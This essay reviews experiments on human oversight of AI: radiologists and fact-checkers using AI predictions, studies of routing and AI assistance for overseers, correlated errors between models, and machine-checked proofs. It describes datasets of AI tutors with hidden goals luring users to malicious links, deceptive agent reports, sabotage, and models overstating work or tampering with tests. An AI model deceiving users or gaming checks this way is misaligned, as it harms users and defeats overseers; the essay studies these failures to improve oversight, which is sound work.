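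No definitive test exists for most of these diseases, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the standard. "Accurate" therefore means close to that average, and an error the specialists shared would count as correct.

By this standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' probability estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the specialists' verdict. Clinical history, however, reduced the average error by 4%. The AI also made the radiologists about 4% slower.

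Gains on some cases and losses on others cancelled out in the average. The radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and got worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. They also improved on cases they would have been unsure about without the AI, and got worse on cases where they would have been confident that the patient was healthy.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources:

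log odds of disease after seeing the AI = *b* × AI's evidence + *d* × radiologist's own log odds

Someone who used both sources perfectly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1 and would count only what the AI's evidence added to their own. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. Suppose a radiologist thinks disease and health equally likely, and the AI's prediction should multiply the odds of disease by ten. She should then put the chance of disease at 91%, but with these weights she would put it at only about 65%.

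Giving the AI too little weight wastes information, but it can't explain why some readings got worse, since even a small adjustment in the right direction improves an estimate. In the best-fitting model, radiologists also made a second mistake by treating the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts this patient's chance at 40%, while the AI, which has analysed the same shadow, gives 30%. If the AI usually gives a higher figure when such a shadow means disease, its 30% is a reason for her to lower her estimate. But if she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she raises her estimate because 30% is well above the usual 10%. With the estimated weights, she ends up at about 50%.

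According to the model, ignoring the overlap pushed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and their errors grew in those readings. This double counting is the basis of Moehring's case for a slightly weaker AI with different information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also shows theoretically that an informative AI can make decisions strictly worse if people misjudge how much its information overlaps with theirs. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the underweighting in a separate experiment as well.

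Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's predicted probability of airspace opacity to work out whether the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist shown the AI's prediction should read each X-ray. If a missed case cost less than about $100, the AI should read almost all of them. Even if the cost was very high, radiologists should read only about half, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists had correctly combined the prediction with their own assessment, it would have been best to show them the prediction whenever they read an X-ray.

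Radiologists can still be misled by an AI's mistakes. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 40 mammograms, and the researchers planted a wrong AI suggestion in 12 of them. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A person can give an AI too little weight on average and still follow it into many of its errors. This experiment also displayed a definite category, which may be easier to adopt than the probability displayed in the other experiment. Its result is more worrying for oversight because it measures what happens when the AI fails.

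### Choosing between the AI, a person and both

If people use AI predictions badly, it may be better to decide in advance who handles each case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this in a two-stage, preregistered experiment on fact-checking. American adults judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web and earned a bonus for each correct verdict. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, and had no web access. The researchers first calibrated its probabilities.

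In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability that the statement was true. The results showed how often people were right at each level of AI confidence. When the AI's probability was 50%, following it would be right 50% of the time, but people were right 62% of the time. When the probability was 24%, calling the statement false would be right 76% of the time, and people were right only 73% of the time. So the best plan was to let the AI decide whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and to leave the rest to people.

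The second stage tested this plan and four others on about 2,000 new participants:

| Who decides | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9 |
| People, shown the AI's probability | 72.3 |
| People, shown one of three levels of AI probability | 72.5 |
| AI alone (calculated) | 73.3 |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7 |
| AI when confident, otherwise people shown its probability | 74.9 |

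All five results came within 1.6 points of the first stage's predictions, which strongly supports the method. The best plan beat the AI alone, so people did contribute. But nearly all of the gain came from sending them the right statements. Showing them the AI's probability on those statements added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

The fact-checkers made a different mistake from the radiologists. In the same kind of model, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8, which is close to ideal, but gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6. Correcting this overconfidence would have added 1.7 points to their accuracy, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This is still a guess, since there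 was only one experiment on each group. The difference matters for training because teaching the fact-checkers to trust the AI more would not address their main error.

People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability for it was 100% than when it was 50%. This did little damage to accuracy here, but it means people looked least carefully at the AI's most confident answers.

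In August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues used the first-stage curve to predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, this time with web access. The share of statements best left to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the predicted gain over full automation fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. If people saw the new model's probabilities and made every final decision, they would be right 83.0% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the model alone. These predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

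Under the best plan with the new model, nobody would look at the 86% of statements on which the AI is confident, including any it gets wrong. How well the plan works depends on how closely the AI's probabilities match the truth. The researchers could check this because they had a database of labelled statements. An organisation without one could easily miss a decline in the accuracy of the confident answers.

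Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the database, and judged that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that proportion held across all the disagreements, the model's true error rate would be about 5% instead of the measured 13.6%. Twenty statements are too few for a firm estimate, but they suggest that a test set that was good enough for GPT-4o is no longer accurate enough to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's errors well.

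### When people and AI fail on the same cases

The fact-checkers could help GPT-4o because they had web access and it didn't. Without an advantage of that kind, knowing when an AI is unsure may be of little use to people.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to guess from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker practised on 20 people and then judged 40 more. They gave their own answer, then chose between it and the AI's. Some workers saw how often the AI was right about similar people, and some had to choose without seeing its answer.

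The confidence scores affected workers' trust as the researchers had hoped. Workers who saw the scores switched to the AI's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't switched about equally often whatever its confidence. But seeing the scores did not make workers' final answers more accurate.

The reason was error overlap. The incomes that were hard for the AI to predict were also hard for the workers. Overall, the workers were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. When the AI was confident, the two seldom disagreed, so trusting it more changed few answers. When it was unsure, workers relied on their own judgment more often, but they were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. Anyone who knew only the confidence score would therefore have done best to accept every AI answer.

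Zhang and colleagues also tried to give people an advantage. They trained a second AI without marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and told workers that they knew something the AI did not. This made no significant difference to accuracy, probably because the change was too small. A person's extra information helps only if it corrects errors the AI makes without it, and the second AI was right on 83% of ordinary cases, compared with 84% for the first.

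*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the pessimistic conclusion of Vaccaro and colleagues comes from paying too little attention to human learning. That seems plausible for studies in which people never find out whether they were right. But Zhang and colleagues' workers and the fact-checkers saw the correct answer after every case, and neither group learned to outperform the AI when they had the final say. Feedback can teach people when to trust an AI, but it can't supply knowledge they lack, at least in a session of about half an hour.

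### Explanations that people can check

Developers often add an explanation to an AI's answer, hoping people will notice when the reasoning is wrong. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues displayed coloured bars showing how much each fact had pushed the AI towards predicting a high or low income. The bars didn't help people decide when to trust the AI, and accuracy, if anything, fell slightly. The experiment had only nine new participants, so it is weak evidence by itself, but Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant benefit from explanations in their much larger sample.

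Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) offers a reason. It reviews earlier experiments on explained advice, whose results were inconclusive and sometimes contradictory, and argues that an explanation is useful only as far as it lets a person verify that the answer is correct. The coloured bars show how the AI reached its answer but don't let a person verify it, because someone can understand exactly how marital status affected the prediction and still not know what the person earned. A fact-checking AI could make its answer verifiable by pointing to the sentence in Wikipedia that settles the matter. Fok and Weld add that most decision tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

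An explanation may persuade people even if they can't check it. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lai and Tan in which explanations improved people's accuracy at spotting deception. The AI was right 87% of the time, while people alone were right only 51% of the time. The explanations led people to accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. This raised their accuracy because the AI was so much more accurate than they were, but they got no better at finding its errors.

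Fok and Weld distinguish two standards for judging how a person relies on an AI. Under the outcome standard, the person should accept the AI's answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Under the strategy standard, the person should follow whichever party is more likely to be right. Someone who accepted every answer from Lai and Tan's AI would have an excellent strategy but would catch none of its mistakes. Many experiments reward good strategy, but an overseer needs to meet the outcome standard.

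Their theory could explain the disappointing results, but so could bad design in most of the explanations. A better test would keep the AI and its answers the same and vary only how easily people can check the explanation.

### An AI whose mistakes suit its users

Almost all of these experiments used an AI trained for its own accuracy. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing an AI designed around people. Its participants were volunteers on Stall Catchers, a website where the public helps Alzheimer's research by watching clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and marking each vessel as flowing or stalled. Each volunteer judged 150 clips, first alone and then with one of three simulated AI assistants. The assistants were equally accurate but differed in how often they missed stalls and raised false alarms.

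The volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones. When the AI missed few stalls but raised more false alarms, the volunteers could reject the false alarms fairly easily, and their accuracy improved. So two AIs with the same score can help the same person by different amounts, depending on which errors they make. Wilder and colleagues had produced this effect in training using recorded human answers, whereas these volunteers could respond to the AI.

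The AI didn't help everyone equally. Novices improved but remained less accurate than the AI. The most skilled volunteers could usually tell when to follow it, and they held steady or improved. Results varied most among volunteers about as accurate as the AI, with some doing better and others worse. An AI tuned to a group's typical weakness may therefore suit some people in that group badly.

Inkpen and colleagues set the balance of errors by hand, so their study tests how people use a complementary AI more than how to train one. It also doesn't show what happens when such an AI starts to miss stalls, the errors that volunteers are least likely to catch. Dratsch and colleagues planted errors, but in an AI that had not been tuned to its readers.

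The tasks are also short. A fact-checker spent an average of 47 seconds on a statement and a radiologist 2.8 minutes on a patient, whereas checking a long proof or a large computer program could take days. Researchers also need to know the right answers to score a team, so these experiments leave out the work that is hardest to oversee. A direct test for oversight blind spots would train one AI to complement its users and another for accuracy alone, secretly make both worse on the cases people find hard, and count how many users noticed.

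## Experiments in which people oversee AI with AI help

The radiologists, fact-checkers and volunteers in those experiments mostly judged things that no AI had made. An overseer often has to judge what an AI wrote or did, and may need another AI's help to do so. Scalable oversight methods give people this help so that they can judge AI work they could not judge unaided. Rishub Jain led or co-led three linked studies of whether routing and assistance improve such judgments. The first found a clear gain over AI alone, but the other two, which covered a wider range of tasks, found almost none.

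### Checking facts in a chatbot's answers

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users, and asked crowd workers whether each was accurate. They treated the majority verdict of three raters specially trained in fact-checking as ground truth. An AI built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the same sentences. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. It made 50 attempts at each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed.

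The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of crowd workers was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the crowd 71.3%. Sending those sentences to the crowd and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain is probably overstated a little, although a range of other cut-offs also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

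Most of the remaining errors were in sentences that no crowd worker reviewed under this plan. The AI made about 236 errors. About 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people, and the other 125 or so were among the 1,638 sentences on which the AI was confident. Even perfect reviewers would have left those 125 or so errors in place, so the plan could not have exceeded about 93.5% accuracy.

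Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could also help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They divided crowd workers into ten groups of about 70. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's work. Three of the groups show the pattern on the 280 sentences:

| What people saw | Right when the AI was right (%) | Right when the AI was wrong (%) | Right overall (%) |
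|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86 | about 45 | 69.8 |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's own accuracy.)

With the fullest of these displays, people did slightly better on average than with no help, though the difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, however, they did worse than random guessing. Only search results with quotations helped people when the AI was right without hurting their performance when it was wrong. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, because a quotation from a reliable website can show whether a sentence is accurate even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

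Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the over-reliance. In a further experiment, people who scored at least 80% earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay. With this incentive, unaided people's accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong rose from about 61% to 67%, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts accepted its mistakes as much as before.

When crowd workers with quotations took over the 280 sentences and voted, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round with the same pool of workers, individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. On the 280 sentences, the full display, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Help that suits beginners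 can therefore hold back more experienced people, which an organisation would miss if it tested its display only once.

### Why the gain almost disappeared on other tasks

Fact-checking suits human overseers fairly well, since they can search the web too. Xu and colleagues tried a similar approach with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,886 items from nine sources, including graduate-level science questions, long stories, logic puzzles and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. They left one source out of the routing test because GPT-5-mini was right on 98.3% of it. They tuned their routing rules on a separate part of the data.

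On the 952 test items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and small groups of crowd workers were right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rule reached 69.3%. That gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four items, and a study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it is unclear whether routing helped.

People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing between them would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which items those were. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer from the AI has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. On a sample from all the sources, the best version of GPT-5-mini's confidence scored about 0.8, but on the three sources that tested for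 deception, every version scored about 0.5.

People also had the most to add in detecting deception. In one set of transcripts, an AI tutor had a hidden goal, such as getting the user to click a suspicious link or reveal a researcher's email address. People noticed when the tutor steered the conversation towards the email address, which GPT-5-mini missed, but they missed suspicious links that GPT-5-mini noticed. Combining their judgments would work well if someone knew which kind of trick to expect, but the AI's confidence didn't indicate that.

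Xu and colleagues also gave people help with the items the AI was least confident about. In one version, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On 122 test items, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. When the AI's answer was right, people improved from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. In those cases they adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time.

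In the other version, the AI split each item into subtasks, did the ones it was confident about, asked people to do the rest, and then wrote the final answer itself. This worked well for questions that required looking up several facts, but it produced the wrong answer on all 17 test items about deception. In one transcript, a tutor giving gardening advice tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided this item into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None of them covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the people who might have spotted the trick had no subtask in which to report it. The way the AI divided the work created an oversight blind spot in a task that people could do quite well alone.

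### Opportunity, risk and the perfect router

Shi and colleagues ran the largest of the three studies, with 3,957 items from eight datasets, all relevant to AI safety. People decided, for example, whether a trading agent's report to its manager was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse a task. In total, 416 crowd workers gave 35,613 judgments. Three people judged each item unaided, three judged it with one form of AI help, and three with another. Each group's answer was the most common one among its three members.

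Shi and colleagues describe the chance to combine people and a model with two quantities:

- The *opportunity* is the share of items on which people are right and the model is wrong.
- The *risk* is the share on which people are wrong and the model is right.

Always following people instead of the model would gain the opportunity and lose the risk. A perfect router would follow people only where they were right and the model was wrong, so

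accuracy of the perfect router = model's accuracy + opportunity

No real router can do this reliably without knowing the right answers. The formula gives the most that any method of choosing between the two answers could achieve. For unaided groups and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the items divided like this:

| | Model right (%) | Model wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8 | 12.7 (opportunity) |
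| People wrong | 15.5 (risk) | 22.0 |

The unaided groups were right on 62.5% of items and the model on 65.3%. A perfect router, which picks the correct answer whenever either has it, would have reached 78.0%, a large gain of 12.7 percentage points over the model alone. If their errors had been unrelated, the gain would have been about 21.7 points, so overlapping errors removed about nine points of possible corrections.

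Both were wrong on 22% of items, so choosing between their answers could not have helped on those items. If the question is yes or no, two wrong answers must agree, so an overseer who investigated only disagreements would never look at those items.

These percentages don't show how often people could correct an AI in everyday use. Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which a test model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect model leaves people little to correct. They rejected a set of computer programs with hidden backdoors because the model was right on 95.8% of it, which left at most 4.2% for people to correct.

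The answer keys are imperfect too, since Shi and colleagues required only 90% of the labels to be right. In one set of agent transcripts, the label appears to record whether sabotage succeeded, so an agent that tried and failed could be labeled innocent. Some of the apparent corrections and errors may therefore be mistakes in the answer key.

### Following 100 errors

Shi and colleagues tested two forms of assistance. In the first, people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, each with a short argument for it. The answers appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, to discourage people from picking the model's top answer by default. In the second, Google's Gemini 3 Flash divided each item into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. People could edit those answers and had to supply the missing ones.

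With the candidate answers, the groups' average accuracy fell from 62.5% to 61.7%, and on items that Sonnet had got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With the subtasks, average accuracy rose to 64.5%, but on items that Gemini had got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

It may seem odd that people could improve on average while correcting fewer of the model's errors. The explanation is that the model was right more often than it was wrong. For every 100 errors, Gemini gave about 173 right answers, and help that pulled people towards its answers had more chances to do good than harm:

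| | Unaided groups right | Groups with subtasks right |
|---|---|---|
| On the 100 items Gemini got wrong | 36 | 22 |
| On the 173 items Gemini got right | 135 | 154 |
| Total out of 273 | 171 | 176 |

With help, the groups gained 19 right answers and lost 14. Gemini already had all 19 that they gained, but the 14 they lost were corrections that only people could have supplied. A perfect router choosing between Gemini and the unaided groups would have been right on 76.6% of items, compared with about 71.4% if it used the groups that had help, even though those groups were more accurate.

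Assistance did improve oversight in one way, by halving the false alarms. The groups would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one 19 times with help, compared with 38 times without it. That saves a lot of work if somebody has to investigate every objection. Accepting more missed errors in exchange is reasonable if false alarms are a serious burden and missed errors do little harm, but not if human review is meant to catch a few dangerous mistakes. It is also bad for training, because a developer who used the assisted groups' verdicts as the correct answers would have the right answer to only 22 of the model's errors instead of 36.

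In one dataset of detailed plans for a household robot, people caught fewer unsafe plans when they had AI help. Unaided groups rejected 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for groups given candidate answers and 84.9% for groups given subtasks. But with help, people became better at accepting the safe plans.

Showing people an alternative to the model's top-ranked answer did little to prevent this. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where the model's top-ranked answer was wrong but another candidate on the screen was right. Among people who chose one of the candidates, only 11% picked the right one in the dataset on deception, and 16% in a dataset on which of two replies a user preferred. Picking at random would have done better. People didn't know which answer the model had ranked first, so they weren't just copying its ranking. Either the model's argument for the wrong answer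 was more persuasive, or people chose that answer for the same reasons the model had ranked it first.

One item shows how a persuasive argument can lead people to overlook an obvious contradiction. A user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend", and the chatbot chose an answer that assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the chatbot said it had no information about it. All three unaided people judged this reply deceptive. The candidate answers included arguments for both sides. One argument was that the reply was truthful because the user had never stated a gender, and another was that the chatbot's earlier answer had implied one. Two of the three people who saw these arguments accepted the reply as honest.

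The subtasks were meant to get people to work on the parts that were difficult for the model. But in the dataset on cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of them, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank. People ended up reviewing the model's answers, the passive work that delegation was supposed to avoid.

### How much of the fall the assistance caused

These results don't prove that assistance caused the loss of corrections. Shi and colleagues recruited people for each condition in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the people who got help may have differed from those who didn't. But the assisted groups did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as we would expect if people moved towards the model's answers. People who were weaker judges overall would have done worse on both kinds of items.

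Jain and colleagues compared separate groups from a single pool of workers and found the same pattern when they showed verdicts with reasoning. In Xu and colleagues' study, however, people corrected no fewer errors with help than without it, though they corrected few even without help. Assistance therefore carries a serious risk of this loss but does not always cause it.

Poor help may explain part of this result. Shi and colleagues let Sonnet and Gemini search the web when measuring the models' own accuracy on factual questions, but not when the models were helping people. On one set of factual questions, the candidate answers reduced people's accuracy by 26.3 percentage points, while on a small set of questions about bias and fairness, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points. Each kind of help came from only one model, so it's impossible to separate the effect of the method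 from the effect of the model.

All the participants were crowd workers. Experts might hold on to their own judgment better, or they might lose more by giving it up. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI at work has barely begun. Someone reviewing an agent in their own job may know what it was supposed to do, but they may also have much less time for each decision and be less inclined to check after weeks of reassuring experience.

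### Why routers missed the useful corrections

A router could still use the corrections people did make if it could predict which ones to follow. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and pairing of people with a model. On average, routing was 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using whichever was better, the people or the model. Even this figure favors routing, because for each combination it uses the routing rule that did best on the test items.

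Some pairings did help. Across all test items, Sonnet was right 67.0% of the time, and the best rule for combining it with unaided groups raised accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points. A perfect router, which would always choose the better source for each item, would have raised it by 12.1 points.

The confidence signals were somewhat informative. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68, while agreement within a group of people scored 0.64. But a router that relies on such signals fails when a model is consistently wrong. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer in all five of its attempts. One rule treated this consistency as full confidence and so discarded 39 corrections people made. Another rule, fitted to Gemini's past results, never followed people and so missed all 418 of their corrections.

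Shi and colleagues also tried routing questions by content. They wrote rules based on the patterns Xu and colleagues had found, such as sending social manipulation to people and technical sabotage to the AI, and had a language model apply the rules to each question. On average, this did no better than using the AI alone, which suggests that patterns found in one collection of tasks don't carry over well to another.

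On the three datasets about unsafe actions and deception, the content rules and a consistency-based rule all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections, compared with only 3 to 4% on the other five datasets. An organisation could therefore try several of these routers, find that they agreed, and still discard most of what its reviewers had noticed about dangerous behaviour.

Assistance can also make routing harder. People who worked with subtasks reported more confidence, so the router selected their answers more often. Combining Gemini with these people gave slightly lower accuracy than combining it with unaided people, although the difference was small enough to be chance.

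### Replacing human checkers with a second model

If people are hard to use well, a developer might have another AI check the model instead. Whether this works depends on how much the two AIs' errors overlap. Shi and colleagues measured overlap with a correlation that is 0 when two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when they are right and wrong on exactly the same items. The correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini.

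Unaided groups and Gemini were almost equally accurate on the test items, at 64.6% and 64.9%. But of every 100 errors that Sonnet made, the unaided groups had the right answer to about 37 and Gemini to about 24. Replacing the people with Gemini would have lost about a third of the possible corrections.

People had that advantage only when they worked alone. When they saw Sonnet's candidate answers, they were right on only about 21 of every 100 items that Sonnet got wrong, measured on a slightly larger set of items. They were then less useful than another model as a second opinion, and cost much more. A developer who keeps people in the process because they think differently from the AI may lose that benefit by showing them the AI's answer first.

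Other research also finds that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes overlapped more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. If this continues, AI checkers will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but a larger share of those mistakes will match the mistakes of the system they check. Using a checker with a different design may not prevent this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the two tended to make the same mistakes.

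*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, and contrasts this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These figures are not comparable with the 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, because they measure how far each forecast was from the outcome, and all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. In Byun and Wilder's data, the errors of GPT-5 and human forecasters were even more closely correlated. A high correlation in forecasting therefore doesn't by itself show that models think alike in a way that people don't.

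A low correlation between two models' errors can also mislead, because the share of cases on which both are wrong matters more for oversight. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors but didn't shrink their shared blind spot. This can happen when the less similar model is also less accurate. If two models each err on 10% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 6.4% of cases. If a model that errs on 25% of cases replaces one of them and the correlation falls to 0.35, both are wrong on about 7%.

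An AI checker's great advantage is that it can check every item. In 1,000 items like those in the test, Sonnet would make about 330 errors. Gemini could check all 1,000 and would have the right answer for about 79 of the items Sonnet got wrong. If the budget allowed unaided people to check only 100 items chosen at random, they would have the right answer for about 12 such items. The number of errors people catch is therefore a weak reason to keep them. A better reason is that they catch some errors no available model would find. In all eight datasets, the groups were right on some items that both Sonnet and Gemini got wrong.

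None of the three studies used a model trained to complement its overseers. Unaided people should catch more than 37 of every 100 errors by such a model, because more of the errors would be in areas where people are strong. But if the model's help drew people towards its answers everywhere, as help from Sonnet and Gemini seems to have done, people could stop catching even the errors its training had left for them.

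## Experiments and systems that make AI work easier to check

The crowd workers in those studies mostly had no quick way to test an answer, but plenty of AI work is easier to check. If most of the work that moves to AI is easier to check, two premises of the worry about oversight no longer hold, because people can check some things they do badly and machines can check others.

### Rewards that a program can check

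Current training methods give some reason to expect this. In reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, a model attempts a problem many times and a program scores each attempt, such as by comparing the final number with an answer key or running code against tests. Suppose the model makes ten attempts and gets two right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.2. A common version of the method weights each attempt by its distance from the average, so it reinforces each right attempt with a weight of 0.8 and discourages each wrong one with a weight of 0.2. If all ten attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. No human rater takes part, so the model isn't penalised for being right where people are wrong.

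Wei generalises from this to a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked, not only passed or failed. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses scores to improve its guesses on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size. According to Karpathy, programmers used to automate tasks whose rules they could write down, and developers can now automate tasks whose results they can score.

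Wei therefore expects AI to be strongest on the tasks that are easiest to check, which may not be the tasks people are worst at. Redwood Research's account of AI overstating its work on hard-to-check tasks fits that prediction.

However, Wei's evidence supports a weaker claim than his law makes. He points out that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark that is hard to check would struggle to become popular, so the popular ones would be easy to check even if AI were improving just as fast on tasks that aren't. The law also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", which makes it hard to refute with an unsolved problem.

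The bigger difficulty for oversight, which also arose with the pathology slides, is that the right answers may be available in training but not in use. A user who brings the model a new problem has no answer key, so training may make a model strong at the questions whose answers its users can't check. The program also measures only part of what matters. A bad argument gets full marks if it happens to end in the right number, and so does broken code if the model has learned to tamper with the tests.

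### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics largely avoids both difficulties, because a proof assistant can check every step of an argument, even when nobody has made the argument before. In Lean, the best-known proof assistant, users write definitions, the theorem statement and the proof in a programming language, and a core program called the kernel accepts only steps that follow from the ones before. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, no matter how long the proof is or who wrote it.

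Checking by hand is slow and sometimes fails. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took him a year to repair. In 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude rewrote a simplified version of his proof in Lean in 11 days. The researcher in charge only gave occasional instructions about what to prove next. The result has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. No one is likely to read it all, but people can still know that the theorem follows from Lean's three standard axioms.

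The company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages and was written by roughly 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by its staff, turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. This was a stricter check than decades of expert reading. The formalization had to depart from the published record in 34 noteworthy places, besides correcting many small slips. The most substantial problem was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

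Both projects started from proofs that people had already found. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI released on 23 November 2026, are new mathematics by AI. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. A computer can compute the determinant of an *n* × *n* grid in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Since the late 1970s, theorists had suspected that this is impossible for the permanent using only addition and multiplication.

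The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof puts the number of steps at no less than about

2^((log *n*)^(4/3))

with a constant in the exponent. If that constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, this is *n*² when *n* is 256 and *n*³ when *n* is about 134 million, and it eventually overtakes every fixed power. The result is an algebraic relative of the question whether P equals NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Fortnow explains that it doesn't settle that question.

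Testing could not have proved this, because infinitely many calculations would always remain untried. Both companies supplied Lean proofs. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote a day later that he understood little of the arguments so far, but that Lean certifies them to a standard well beyond what a journal would require. Aaronson, an expert on the subject, could therefore know that the theorem was true before he understood why.

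### What people still have to judge

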